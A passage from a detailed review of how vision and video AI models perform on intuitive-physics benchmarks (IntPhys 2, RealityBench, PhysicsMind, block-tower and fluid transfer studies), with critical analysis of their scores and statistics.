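where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

### V-JEPA on the original IntPhys

V-JEPA is a video encoder from Meta. In training, it receives videos with parts missing and learns to predict a numerical representation of those parts, not their pixels. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used these predictions to measure surprise:

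1. The encoder turns a few frames into numbers.
2. A second network, the predictor, estimates the numbers for the frames that follow.
3. The encoder processes those later frames too. The surprise is the difference between the estimate and the actual result.
4. The researchers repeat this along the whole video and average the surprise. Of two matched videos, the one with the higher average counts as the model's choice for the impossible one.

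V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, 66% from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel, without having trained on any of these plausibility benchmarks. Untrained copies of the network scored close to 50% on IntPhys, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and an encoder that predicts pixels did little better. On IntPhys's private test set, V-JEPA did at least as well as people on every physical property. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can acquire intuitive physics by learning to predict video in this way, without built-in knowledge of objects.

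The results were already uneven, though. A smaller version of V-JEPA clearly beat the untrained networks on object permanence, but not on solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on solidity or gravity in InfLevel. The untrained networks scored 58% on GRASP's support pairs, which suggests that the possible and impossible videos differed in some simple way that a network could detect without learning any physics.

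### The design of IntPhys 2

IntPhys and *IntPhys 2* both use groups of four videos. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in the way:

| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | Possible | Impossible |
| No brick | Impossible | Possible |

This addresses the objection that Bogartz and colleagues raised to the drawbridge experiment, where the impossible event was also the one with the familiar motion. Suppose that a change of course adds an amount t to a model's surprise, whatever the setting, and that an impossible event adds v. The surprise at the impossible video minus the surprise at the possible one is then

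- with the brick: v − t
- without the brick: v + t

Both differences are positive only if v is larger than the absolute value of t. A model that reacts mainly to the motion gets one pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%.

IntPhys 2 mainly changes the scenes. It uses photorealistic videos made in Unreal Engine, a game engine, with moving shadows and varied lighting. All the tests involve occlusion, meaning that something is out of view for a time. An object may pass behind another one, or the camera may turn away and back.

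The benchmark has 1,416 videos. A debug set of 60 includes repeated versions of the same scene with tiny differences, such as drifting clouds, to check whether such changes affect a model's answers. The main set has 1,012 videos, which range from coloured shapes in plain surroundings to realistic objects against complex backgrounds. The remaining 344 form the held-out split, which has moving cameras and distracting objects. The designers released these videos without the answers, and Meta FAIR scores submissions on its leaderboard.

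The scores below are in per cent, with a chance level of 50%:

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

Scores fell sharply for the three models that had done well on IntPhys. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 56%, but its score was already low. The new scenes were not too hard for people, although the human score is a majority vote of three annotators. If their mistakes were independent, each annotator was right about 89% of the time on the main set.

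The ranking did not hold either. Cosmos-4B, a video generator, fell from third place to last. Across the six models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.2, with the two tied models sharing a rank. The order on IntPhys 2 means little, though, because the scores are close together. The order on the original IntPhys is also uncertain. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) tested several sizes of V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 on it. V-JEPA 2 was ahead at one size, by 96.9% to 92.2%, and V-JEPA was slightly ahead at the next, by 89.4% to 88.5%.

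### Possible reasons for the drop

V-JEPA may never have learned the physics that IntPhys was meant to test, or it may have learned it but been unable to apply it to the new videos. Memory is a plausible obstacle, because objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2 than in earlier benchmarks and these encoders typically process 16 to 32 frames at a time. At eight frames per second, 16 frames cover two seconds, so if a ball spends three seconds behind a wall, the model no longer has the frames that showed it going in. At two frames per second, 16 frames cover eight seconds, but the motion becomes jerky and harder to predict. A model that fails for this reason may still have learned that hidden objects continue to exist. Rendering the same scenes with shorter occlusions would test this.

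Camera movement and realism explain less than one might expect. The encoders were also close to chance with a fixed camera, and both versions of V-JEPA did better when the camera moved. Plainer surroundings did not help V-JEPA 2, which scored 54.0% on the easy scenes and 59.4% on the hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the more usual pattern, scoring 64.4% on easy scenes and 54.5% on hard ones. These subsets are small, and differences in the scenes may partly explain the gap between camera settings.

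The designers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and report the best run on the main set, which makes low scores look slightly better than they are. Judging by the percentages, the encoders' scores are based on 506 pairs. With random guessing on that many pairs, the best of 12 independent runs would average about 53.6%, almost the same as V-JEPA's 53.8%. Runs on the same videos are not independent, so choosing the best one raises the score by less than this. V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is harder to explain by luck. The held-out scores avoid the problem because the designers ran each model on that split only once, with the settings that had worked best on the main set.

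Garrido and colleagues also chose the number of context frames that gave the best score for each model and physical property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) instead used one setting for all 2,048 of the GRASP pairs it tested, and V-JEPA scored 50.7%, compared with 66% in the original study. The two studies may have used different versions of V-JEPA, so the settings may not explain the whole difference. Choosing the best setting can't account for the drop from IntPhys to IntPhys 2, since both scores benefited from it.

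The table also mixes two tasks. The encoders compared two matched videos, whereas the vision-language models and people judged each video alone, which is harder because some videos of possible events are hard to predict. The vision-language models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several newer open models scored higher on IntPhys 2 when given descriptions of similar events and the physical rules behind them. The paper suggests that vision-language models tend to assume an event is possible because nearly all the videos they train on show real events.

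### What V-JEPA's surprise measures

Later experiments altered the test videos to find out what triggers V-JEPA's surprise. A ball that suddenly appears somewhere else breaks the laws of physics, but it also produces motion that is rare in ordinary footage. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026, *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*) therefore flipped videos from GRASP and IntPhys left to right or upside down, or played them backwards. All three changes preserve the statistics of the motion. A mirrored video is still physically possible, but an upside-down one in which objects fall upwards is not. On GRASP, V-JEPA showed surprise at upside-down and reversed videos but not at mirrored ones, as it should if it understands gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, it showed surprise at the mirrored ones instead. The results appeared in a conference abstract without scores, so the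 size of the effects is unknown.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, used a four-way design like that of IntPhys. In their videos, a falling sphere reaches either a solid platform or an opening, and then either stops or keeps falling. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average prediction error when the sphere stopped, whether at the platform or the opening. At the opening, its error was therefore higher for the impossible event, in which the sphere stopped with nothing beneath it, than for the possible one. At the platform, its error was lower for the impossible event, in which the sphere fell through the solid surface. In the earlier formula, t was larger than v.

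Hristov and colleagues then chose the error level that best separated possible from impossible videos in a different set of scenes. With that cut-off, V-JEPA 2 was right 80.7% of the time over the opening and 27.1% on the platform, an average of 53.9%. It flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible. A small test with only the opening would have made V-JEPA 2 look quite good at detecting violations. In clips from Physion++, a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 tended to have a higher error when the researchers replaced the clip with a single repeated frame.

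Averaging surprise over a whole video can also hide where it occurs. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible and calculated the surprise there separately. On pairs about continuous motion, a small V-JEPA model trained on footage from cameras worn by young children scored about 80% using the whole picture but only 54% using the marked area. Much of its success must have come from other parts of the picture. A much larger V-JEPA model improved from about 68% to 73% when only the marked area was used, so the original results for large models may not have the same problem.

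The two methods disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs for another small model, tested partway through its training. This disagreement is less striking because the model was right on fewer than half of the pairs by either method.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* found that, on IntPhys 2, the surprise curves of several V-JEPA models were often nearly the same for the possible and impossible versions of a video, so noise could easily decide which version had the higher average surprise.

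An encoder may contain information about the violation that its prediction error does not reflect. Punzo and colleagues trained small classifiers on some labelled IntPhys 2 scenes and tested them on other scenes. They counted a scene as correct only if both possible videos got higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones, which random scores would achieve one time in six. The best classifiers reached 73.9% with VideoMAE and 66.0% with V-JEPA 2, although the V-JEPA 2 result varied a lot between runs. Hristov and colleagues, who used simpler classifiers and judged each video separately, got only 58% for V-JEPA 2 and 49% for a newer version of VideoMAE.

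Training classifiers did not remove the gap between old and new scenes. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) applied the same method to several benchmarks, and every model scored between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2, well below its results on IntPhys and InfLevel. The ranking of the three video generators also changed. These results are evidence that the encoders contain some information about physical violations, but not that they have the general understanding suggested by a score of 98% on IntPhys.

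### From simulated scenes to real ones

*REALITYBENCH* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a ranking of models can carry over from rendered pictures to photographs. It tested 26 vision-language models on 1,378 rendered pictures of rooftop solar installation and vehicle repair. The models had to judge whether a picture was good enough to document the work, and to answer questions about what it showed. The renderer imitated phone cameras, including blur, sensor noise and image compression.

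For three questions, the researchers also had real photographs and ran 22 of the models on them:

- What number does the tape measure show? They took 133 readings from 84 photographs of everyday objects.
- Which side of the car is visible? They used 117 pictures.
- How severe is the damage to the car? They used 63 pictures.

The rank correlations between scores on rendered and real pictures ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 and were lowest for damage severity. The tasks' order of difficulty also held, with the tape measure hardest and the side of the car easiest. On the rendered pictures, the models read the tape to within an eighth of an inch 11% of the time on average, and the best model did so 36% of the time.

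These correlations are high enough to help a developer choose which models to try first. They are less useful for choosing between two leading models, because the tested models ranged from 3 billion parameters to the largest commercial ones, and a test can separate strong models from weak ones without ordering the best correctly. With only 63 photographs of damage, chance could reverse the ranking of two similar models. The damage ratings also came from one person. The questions are about properties and layout, so the result may not apply to predictions about motion.

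Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsMind*, got a very different result for mechanics. They filmed tabletop experiments on balance and recreated them in a two-dimensional simulator, then asked nine models about each object's centre of mass. The scores are in per cent:

| Model | Real videos | Simulated videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| o4-mini | 52.5 | 27.5 |
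| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 32.5 |
| Grok-4 | 42.5 | 27.5 |
| GLM-4.5V | 35.0 | 37.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.0 | 37.5 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.03, so the models' ranking on the real videos did not predict their ranking on the simulated ones. All five closed models did worse on the simulated videos. Mak and colleagues suggest that these models have trained on many web images that look like real tabletops and few that look like simple drawings. If so, their skill depends partly on how a scene looks, even when the physics is the same.

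The numbers are too weak to establish this. Judging by the percentages, each column seems to cover about 40 questions, so one answer changes a score by 2.5 points, and a correlation based on nine models is very uncertain. Some results are also inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 scores 25% on the real videos here but 48% on centre of mass in the main results, and GPT-5's scores on the two types of question appear the other way round. On simulated questions about position, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 5%, far below the 25% that Mak and colleagues give for guessing. They may have misread the drawings in some consistent way, which would be a problem with perception, not mechanics.

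The difference from RealityBench may come from how the images look. Perrault and colleagues tried to make renders that looked like phone photographs, whereas Mak and colleagues' simulated scenes are flat drawings. Upadhyay and colleagues also got mixed results when they compared simulated and filmed scenes.

### Collisions under unfamiliar rules

A designer can also keep the look of the scenes and change the physics. In *InPhyRe Discovers*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) used simulated collisions between coloured shapes, similar to those in CLEVRER. In some sets, the collisions follow rules that don't exist in nature. For example, a moving object may hit another of equal mass and continue at the same speed, or red objects may pass through everything else. The model is given a few example videos with questions and answers, then the first frame of a new video, and has to predict the result of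 the collision. The examples contain enough information to work out the rule and answer correctly.

The table compares two commercial models under ordinary physics and under changed rules, with two examples each time. The scores are in per cent, and each question has four options:

| Changed rule | Gemini 2 Flash, ordinary → changed | GPT-4.1 mini, ordinary → changed |
|---|---|---|
| A moving object keeps its speed after hitting another | 92 → 71 | 74 → 5 |
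| An object's vertical speed increases when it hits a wall | 99 → 98 | 93 → 32 |
| Only red objects break the rule for momentum | 92 → 16 | 74 → 7 |
| Only red objects pass through others | 92 → 11 | 74 → 7 |

Scores well below 25% suggest that the models kept making the same wrong prediction, perhaps the one that ordinary physics would give. The two rules about red objects were the hardest for Gemini 2 Flash. The examples for these rules include red objects and objects of other colours, which behave normally, so the model has to notice that colour matters and can't repeat the same answer.

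High scores under the changed rules are not good evidence of learning from the videos either. Sreekumar and Boddeti tested 13 open models with three examples, then replaced the example videos with frames from unrelated ones and kept the questions and answers. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 86.8% of combinations of model and rule. The models had apparently copied a pattern from the text. For example, three written answers are enough to reveal a rule that always increases the vertical speed.

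Most open models did much worse when the examples did not include correct written answers. The researchers paired the videos with randomly chosen answers to show the models the format, and these answers may have misled the models and caused part of the drop.

Several models scored better under one changed rule, which makes objects start to spin after a head-on collision, than under ordinary physics. Sreekumar and Boddeti found that the models already predicted this spin, so a mistake about real physics gave them the right answer.

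All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the commercial ones were small, fast versions. Newer models may be better at working out a rule from examples, but higher scores would show that they use the videos only if those scores fell when the videos were replaced with unrelated ones.

### Longer chains of ramps

Designers can make scenes harder by adding more events, without changing the look or the rules. Epoch AI's *Visual Physics Comprehension Test* (VPCT) is a useful starting point because people find it easy. Each of its 100 images shows a ball, several ramps and three buckets, and the model must predict which bucket the ball will end up in. Three volunteers each got every question right, while guessing would get about a third right.

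The prompt tells the model to look at the ball's starting position, follow the angle of each ramp and allow for a slight bounce. Published scores are averages of two or three runs for several models but come from a single run for others, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

A near-perfect score would show that a model can read simple diagrams and follow at least some chains of events from a still image, such as a ball rolling across several ramps. It would be weaker evidence about longer chains, because small errors add up. Suppose an image has four ramps, the model's mistakes are independent, and any mistake leads to the wrong bucket. An overall accuracy of 97% then means that the model gets each ramp right 99.2% of the time. With the same accuracy per ramp, it would get 86% of 20-ramp images right. A perfect result on 100 four-ramp images would not rule this out,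 since a model with a true accuracy of 97% would get all of them right about one time in 20.

The kind of event matters as well as the number of events. On many of these images, a model could probably find the bucket by tracing which way each ramp slopes, without estimating speed or mass. DominoBench's chains are short, but their outcomes can depend on whether a ball outweighs a counterweight. New images with more ramps and the same rules would test only length, while adding a seesaw to a short chain would test a different kind of physics.

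## Whether training on one set of scenes carries over to another

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so when its score drops on new scenes, they have to guess why. Researchers who train a model themselves know what training data they added and can change one thing at a time. They can train it on short towers and test it on tall ones, or keep the towers the same and change the question, then compare the results with the model's results before that training.

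A useful test of training is whether the gain persists when the scenes change in ways that would make no difference to someone who understood the physics. The score on the training task itself reveals little about this. In *Physics Context Builders*, Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on CLEVRER, after which it got 68.4% of the counterfactual questions fully right. GPT-5.5 scored 51.3% on a different selection of CLEVRER scenes. The gap is little reason to think the small model understands collisions better, since it had practised on videos from the same generator.

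Researchers control only part of what a model has been trained on, because they usually start from an existing model. Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, had processed about 1.4 trillion tokens of image-related data before researchers trained it on simulated towers. Its success on a new task may come from that earlier training, so researchers need to compare it with the same model before the tower training.

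### Photographs of real towers

Several of these experiments use the same photographs as their hardest test. Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, painted four wooden cubes and stacked them two, three or four high in front of a white bedsheet. They held a white pole against the top block, then quickly lifted it away so that unstable towers fell. They also used the pole on stable towers, so that its presence would not reveal which towers were unstable. This produced 493 examples, about half of them stable.

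Lerer and colleagues also simulated 180,000 towers, varying the block positions, backgrounds, lighting and camera positions, and trained several neural networks on most of them. The networks scored 84% to 89% on new simulated towers and 66% to 69% on the photographs. People did about as well as the networks on the photographs.

Much of the GoogLeNet network's success on photographs of real towers came from earlier training to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. Without that training, it did equally well on simulated towers, at 86.5%, but its score on real ones fell from 69.0% to 59.2%.

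Lerer and colleagues also left four-block towers out of the training set. GoogLeNet's score on simulated four-block towers fell from 82.3% to 71.3%, still well above chance, while its score on real ones hardly changed. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) describes this generalisation as limited because one of the networks needed at least 100,000 scenes to learn to answer a single question about a narrow range of towers.

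People also find the photographs hard, averaging 65.6% accuracy on a sample of them in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023). The real cubes were slightly irregular, which made some outcomes difficult to predict by eye. So if a model scores over 90% on simulated towers and 60% on these photographs, poor transfer is not the only reason for the drop.

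### Training on towers or pyramids

Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, tested four kinds of transfer with two versions of Qwen2-VL, which have 2 and 7 billion parameters. They used ThreeDWorld, the simulator behind Physion, to make two sets of scenes in a plain grey room:

- Towers of two to seven blocks, each block resting on the one below. The model has to say whether the tower will fall.
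- Pyramids of 3, 6, 10 or 15 blocks, one of them red. The model has to say whether any other block would fall if the red one were not there.

They did not retrain the whole model. They compressed it by storing each parameter in only four bits, froze it, and trained small additions called adapters. If a layer of the model multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

Wx + L₁L₂x

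where training changes only L₁ and L₂. These two matrices are long and thin, with an inner dimension of 16. If W had 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it would contain 16 million numbers and the adapter only 128,000. This saves memory and makes it less likely that the model forgets what it already knew.

Each model trained on 10,000 pictures with correct answers. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored at about chance on every size of tower and pyramid. Afterwards, it scored between 61% and 91% on new scenes of the sizes it had trained on, depending on the task and the number of blocks. Both models scored 68% to 83% on towers of two to four blocks. People averaged 63% on all the towers and 72% on the pyramids, so they often did worse than the models on the kind of scene the models had trained on.

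Models trained on short towers were more accurate than the untrained model on taller ones, but their accuracy fell as the towers grew. Part of the fall is due to difficulty, since people's accuracy also dropped, from 71% on three blocks to 56% on seven. Models trained on towers of five to seven blocks did no better on tall towers than models trained on short ones. This is a success at the second step of generalisation, although it may also mean that tall towers are poor training material.

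Changing the towers' appearance reduced accuracy more. On 100 of Lerer and colleagues' photographs, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on short simulated towers beat chance only when the tower had four blocks, and models trained on simulated towers scored below chance for some tower heights. There were only a few dozen photographs of each height, so the individual scores are uncertain, but the models showed no sign of matching the 68% to 83% they had reached in simulation.

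The benefit disappeared when the question changed. No model trained only on towers or only on pyramids did well on the other task. This is surprising because the pyramid question also requires a judgement about stability. With a three-block pyramid, the model only has to judge whether the other two blocks would be stable without the red one. The models could learn both tasks, since those trained on 5,000 examples of each did well on both.

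These jointly trained models also did better on the real towers, although still not at every height. They were trained on no more pictures than the others, so the improvement must have come from the greater variety. Pyramids look no more like wooden blocks on a bedsheet than simulated towers do, but adding them may have helped because a pattern that works only for simulated towers is less useful to a model that must also answer questions about pyramids.

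Training on people's answers instead of the true outcomes had a similar effect. People's labels for the training towers were right only 63.5% of the time, and the resulting model did slightly worse on simulated towers than one trained on the true outcomes. But it did better on the photographs, and its answers there agreed more closely with people's. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's κ, which adjusts for chance agreement. κ was 0.31 after training on people's answers and 0.10 after training on the true outcomes. Neither kind of training helped with the pyramids. People may judge by features such as an obvious lean, which look much the same in a simulation and a photograph, while training on the true outcomes could reward a model for finding details peculiar to the simulator. The study did not test this explanation.

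### Learning by moving blocks

Children learn about blocks by stacking them and watching them fall, so perhaps the models needed to act as well as look. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with Qwen3-VL-8B, again using adapters and four-bit compression.

They made towers in which every block was perfectly aligned except one. In some pictures the misplaced block was on top of the tower but off centre, and in others it lay on the floor to one side. They trained a separate model on each of four tasks:

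- judging whether a tower with a misplaced top block is stable
- moving the top block left or right to the best position, by giving a single number
- moving the side block left or right until it is in line with the tower, also with a single number
- moving the side block sideways and up onto the tower, with two numbers

Half of the models learned by supervised training, in which they saw the best answer for each picture. The others learned by reinforcement learning, which worked as follows:

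1. The model gives 16 answers to the same picture.
2. A program works out where each answer would put the block and gives it a reward r.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group by calculating (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes the answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

For the tasks with a single number, an answer that leaves the tower stable earns 20e^(−d²), where d is the distance from the best position. An answer at the best position earns 20, and a stable one with d = 1 earns about 7.4. An answer that leaves the tower unstable earns between −2 and 0, and an unreadable answer earns −5.

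The table gives the average score after 10,000 training steps, first for reinforcement learning and then for supervised training. The stability score is the share of correct answers, except that unreadable answers count as −1. The other tasks have a maximum score of 20.

| Trained on | Tested on stability | Tested on top block | Tested on side block, sideways | Tested on side block, sideways and up |
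|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.943 / 0.969 | 10.626 / 12.170 | −0.373 / −0.373 | −0.723 / −0.759 |
| Top block | 0.788 / 0.624 | 19.999 / 20 | −0.152 / −0.256 | −0.535 / −0.582 |
| Side block, sideways | 0.503 / 0.596 | 0.042 / −0.060 | 19.998 / 20 | 3.738 / −5 |
| Side block, sideways and up | −0.264 / 0.506 | 0.750 / −0.214 | 5.396 / 19.316 | 17.313 / 19.860 |

Every model did very well on its own task, and learning by acting gave no clear advantage over seeing the right answers. The most striking failure to transfer was between the two sideways tasks. A model that moved the top block almost perfectly, with an average reward of 19.999, scored −0.152 when the block was on the floor. In both tasks the model gives one number in the same range, the camera is in the same place, and a given number moves the block equally far. The main difference is that the block on the floor has further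 to go. A model that had learned how distance in the picture relates to the number should have coped, but this one seems instead to have learned which numbers go with small displacements.

Other failures in the table are less informative because they concern the form of the answer. The supervised model that had learned to move the side block sideways scored exactly −5 when it also had to move the block up, presumably because it kept giving one number where the task required two. The model that scored −0.264 on stability gave unreadable answers more than half the time, but 74% of its readable answers were correct.

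Training transferred somewhat between judging stability and moving the top block, two tasks that depend on how far the block is off centre. After reinforcement learning on moving the block, the model judged stability correctly 78.8% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 62.4%, but its results table lists that as the supervised model's score.) Not all of this accuracy came from the training, because Qwen3-VL-8B was already above chance. In the other direction, the models trained on stability earned 10.6 and 12.2 points for moving the block. These scores may overstate the transfer, because a model can earn points on a tower that is already stable by leaving the block roughly where it is.

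On 100 of the real photographs, the models trained on stability scored 60% with reinforcement learning and 59% with supervised training. With so few photographs, the 95% margin of error is about ten points either way, so 60% is compatible with the human average of 65.6% and barely distinguishable from guessing. The score of over 94% on simulated towers was a poor guide to performance on the photographs. However, the simulated towers were also simpler, with one misplaced block and a fixed camera, so it is unclear how much of the drop was a failure to transfer.

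Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers, to extract specific information from the models' internal activations. On 600 pictures, probes could recover both the tower's stability and the top block's position from layers throughout the model. They could do so before the model had any training, and neither method changed the results much. The researchers suggest that the models have the information but fail to use it. But they also note that a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to determine stability in these scenes. A probe could succeed by reading those pixels, so its success is weak evidence that the model represents stability itself.

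Several further experiments failed to produce broad transfer:

- A model saw the results of two earlier moves before making its own. It learned the task well but could not do the version with a single picture.
- The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to move the side block and then to judge towers with a misplaced top block. It could do both, but it could not move the top block, which combines an action and a type of scene that it had already met.
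- Training the same model for up to 48,000 steps made it more specialised and removed some of the transfer it had shown earlier.
- A version of Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters, trained to move the top block, improved somewhat at judging stability after supervised training but not after reinforcement learning.

### Signs of transfer

The clearest success in the table is on part of a task the model had already learned. The model trained with supervision to move the side block sideways and up scored 19.316 when only the sideways move was needed. The reinforcement-learning model often still gave two numbers, which made those answers unreadable. It scored 5.396 overall and 12.772 on its readable answers alone. This is an easy test, since the pictures were of the same kind and the correct sideways move was the same.

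How quickly a model learns a second task can reveal knowledge that it cannot yet express in the required form. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues gave up to 100 steps of supervised training on stability to Qwen2.5-VL-7B models that had already learned to move the top block. The original model needed 25 steps to reach 50%. Models whose earlier training had also been supervised passed that level within five steps and scored between 78% and 84% after 100. Some of their head start came from knowing how to format an answer, but after 100 steps the original model also formatted all its answers correctly and was still less accurate. The first task had therefore taught the models something useful for the second, even though they had shown no transfer when tested directly.

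Balazadeh and colleagues tried to make simulated training useful to models that outsiders cannot retrain. They trained PaliGemma-3B, a small open model, to describe the physical properties of a scene in words, and passed its description to a larger model along with the picture and the question. They call the small model a Physics Context Builder. The training scenes were simulated stacks of objects, and the real test consisted of 20 photographs of 3D-printed objects with 100 questions. The scores for whether a stack is stable, in per cent, are:

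| Model | Simulated, alone | Simulated, with description | Real, alone | Real, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.6 | 85.1 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.1 | 84.7 | 36.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5 | 84.9 | 60.0 | 57.9 |

The gains on simulated scenes are large. All three models scored within half a point of each other, which suggests that their answers depended mostly on the description and little on the larger models' own physical reasoning. On the real photographs, GPT-4o's 15-point gain is three more stacks out of 20, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse. Balazadeh and colleagues describe the transfer to real scenes as successful, but 20 photographs are too few to establish this.

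Their results for PaliGemma-3B answering on its own are also mixed. After training on questions about the simulated stacks, it scored 87.6% on stability in simulation. On the real photographs it scored 65.0%, the same as a general-purpose version that had not trained on the stacks, although its errors were more evenly divided between the two answers.

They also varied which questions the small model trained on. Training on descriptive questions, such as how many objects there are, raised its scores on those questions to 100% but left its stability score unchanged at 39.1%. Learning to recognise the objects correctly therefore did not teach the model when they fall.

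*Beyond Static Vision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about transfer. The researchers gave models five frames of a video and asked them to pick the next one from four options. They trained Qwen2-VL and GLM-4.1V only on fluid scenes, then tested them on fluids, including real videos, and on cloth, smoke and sand. Ordinary training on the task barely helped with the other materials. On cloth, Qwen2-VL scored 22.42% before training and 23.64% after, both slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

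Li and colleagues then added motion maps, which are simulator images that show faster-moving liquid in a stronger blue. The models learned to match these maps to videos and use them when reasoning about the next frame. With the same number of training examples, scores on fluids rose by 14.4 points for Qwen2-VL and 20.7 for GLM-4.1V compared with no training, and both models also improved on cloth, smoke and sand. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the maps, because the method also trained the models on written reasoning, some of it from a stronger model. The task may also reward following motion more than understanding what causes it. Still, the result suggests that what models are trained to learn about scenes can matter as much as the number of scenes.

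### More video or different video

The experiments so far added a narrow skill to an existing model. Training a video encoder from scratch gives researchers control over everything it sees. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* used this to compare amounts and kinds of video. The researchers trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of footage from cameras worn by three young children, on the theory that such footage resembles what infants learn from. They compared it with other encoders on 506 pairs of possible and impossible videos from IntPhys 2:

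| Encoder | Training video | Hours | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Children's head cameras | 472 | 50% |
| VideoMAE | Children's head cameras | 472 | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials | 128 | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet video | over 1.73 million | 52% |

V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 13,000 times as much video as the model trained on tutorials and did no better. But with 506 pairs, a difference of four points could easily be chance. All four encoders also failed the test, scoring close to 50%, so it cannot show which kind of training is better. The results are good evidence that more video was not enough to do well on this benchmark, but much weaker evidence that more video does not help a model learn physics.

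Easier tests do separate the models. Xu and Cai trained a small V-JEPA model on footage from a larger collection of about 868 hours of children's head-camera recordings. Its score stayed near 50% on the Physical Concepts videos and rose only to the mid-50s on the original IntPhys. The gaps between its scores and those of a V-JEPA model trained on internet video were much larger than its gains during training. However, the internet-trained model also had about seven times as many parameters in its encoder and had processed about 100 times as many clips, so the comparison does not show whether the gaps came from the amount of video, its variety or the size of the model.

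Children also have far more than 472 hours of visual experience, and they can connect what they see with their own movements. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* proposes adding information about action and motion. The block-moving experiments don't support this idea, but they test it only weakly, because most of the models made a single move and were not shown the result.

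### How far the results reach

The failures are not limited to adapters, which change only a small part of a model's computation and so might teach it something less general than full retraining would. When Li and colleagues retrained all the parameters, ordinary training still failed to carry over from fluids to cloth. Four-bit compression is probably a minor problem, because earlier work that Schulze Buschoff and colleagues cite found that it reduces accuracy only slightly.

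The narrow training scenes are a more serious limitation. When 10,000 pictures all show a tower with one misplaced block from the same angle, a model can get nearly every answer right by learning a rule that works only for those pictures, and nothing in the training favours a more general one. Training on both towers and pyramids improved results on real photographs, and so did GoogLeNet's pretraining on ordinary images. Both results suggest more varied training would transfer better, although training on two block tasks was not enough for a model to do the third.

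None of these studies trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. The largest model showed some transfer after supervised training, but one model on one pair of tasks does not establish a trend. Leading developers train much larger models on far more varied material, and the failures of small models on a few kinds of scene do not show what that training produces. GPT-6.1-Sol predicted some of DominoBench's mechanisms well without hints, but outsiders can't tell whether it was trained on similar scenes. A developer could test whether training carries over by training two copies of a large model, one with simulated towers and one without, and testing both on pyramids and real blocks that neither had seen.

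## What error patterns and internal signals show about how answers are reached

A model can answer a Physion question correctly without identifying the object it is about, since a guess is right half the time. To check for this, *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (Bagdonaviciute and Vineet, 2025) asked models about each part of the problem separately. DominoBench's hints instead supply some of the parts. The study showed six models the opening of clips from Physion and Physion++ and asked them to predict whether a moving object would reach its goal. It also asked five other questions about each clip. Three tested perception by asking which object was moving, what the goal was, and whether something else, such as a hole in a wall, affected the outcome. The other two tested physics by asking how the object would move and how the objects were arranged.

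The table shows how often each model's prediction was right, in per cent, depending on whether it passed every check of that type:

| Model | Perception passed | Perception failed | Physics passed | Physics failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.0 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 54.4 |
| o1 | 54.1 | 50.8 | 60.1 | 48.6 |
| VideoLLaVA-7B | 49.7 | 52.2 | 58.0 | 49.2 |
| VideoLLaVA-NeXT-7B | 39.0 | 36.5 | 38.4 | 36.5 |
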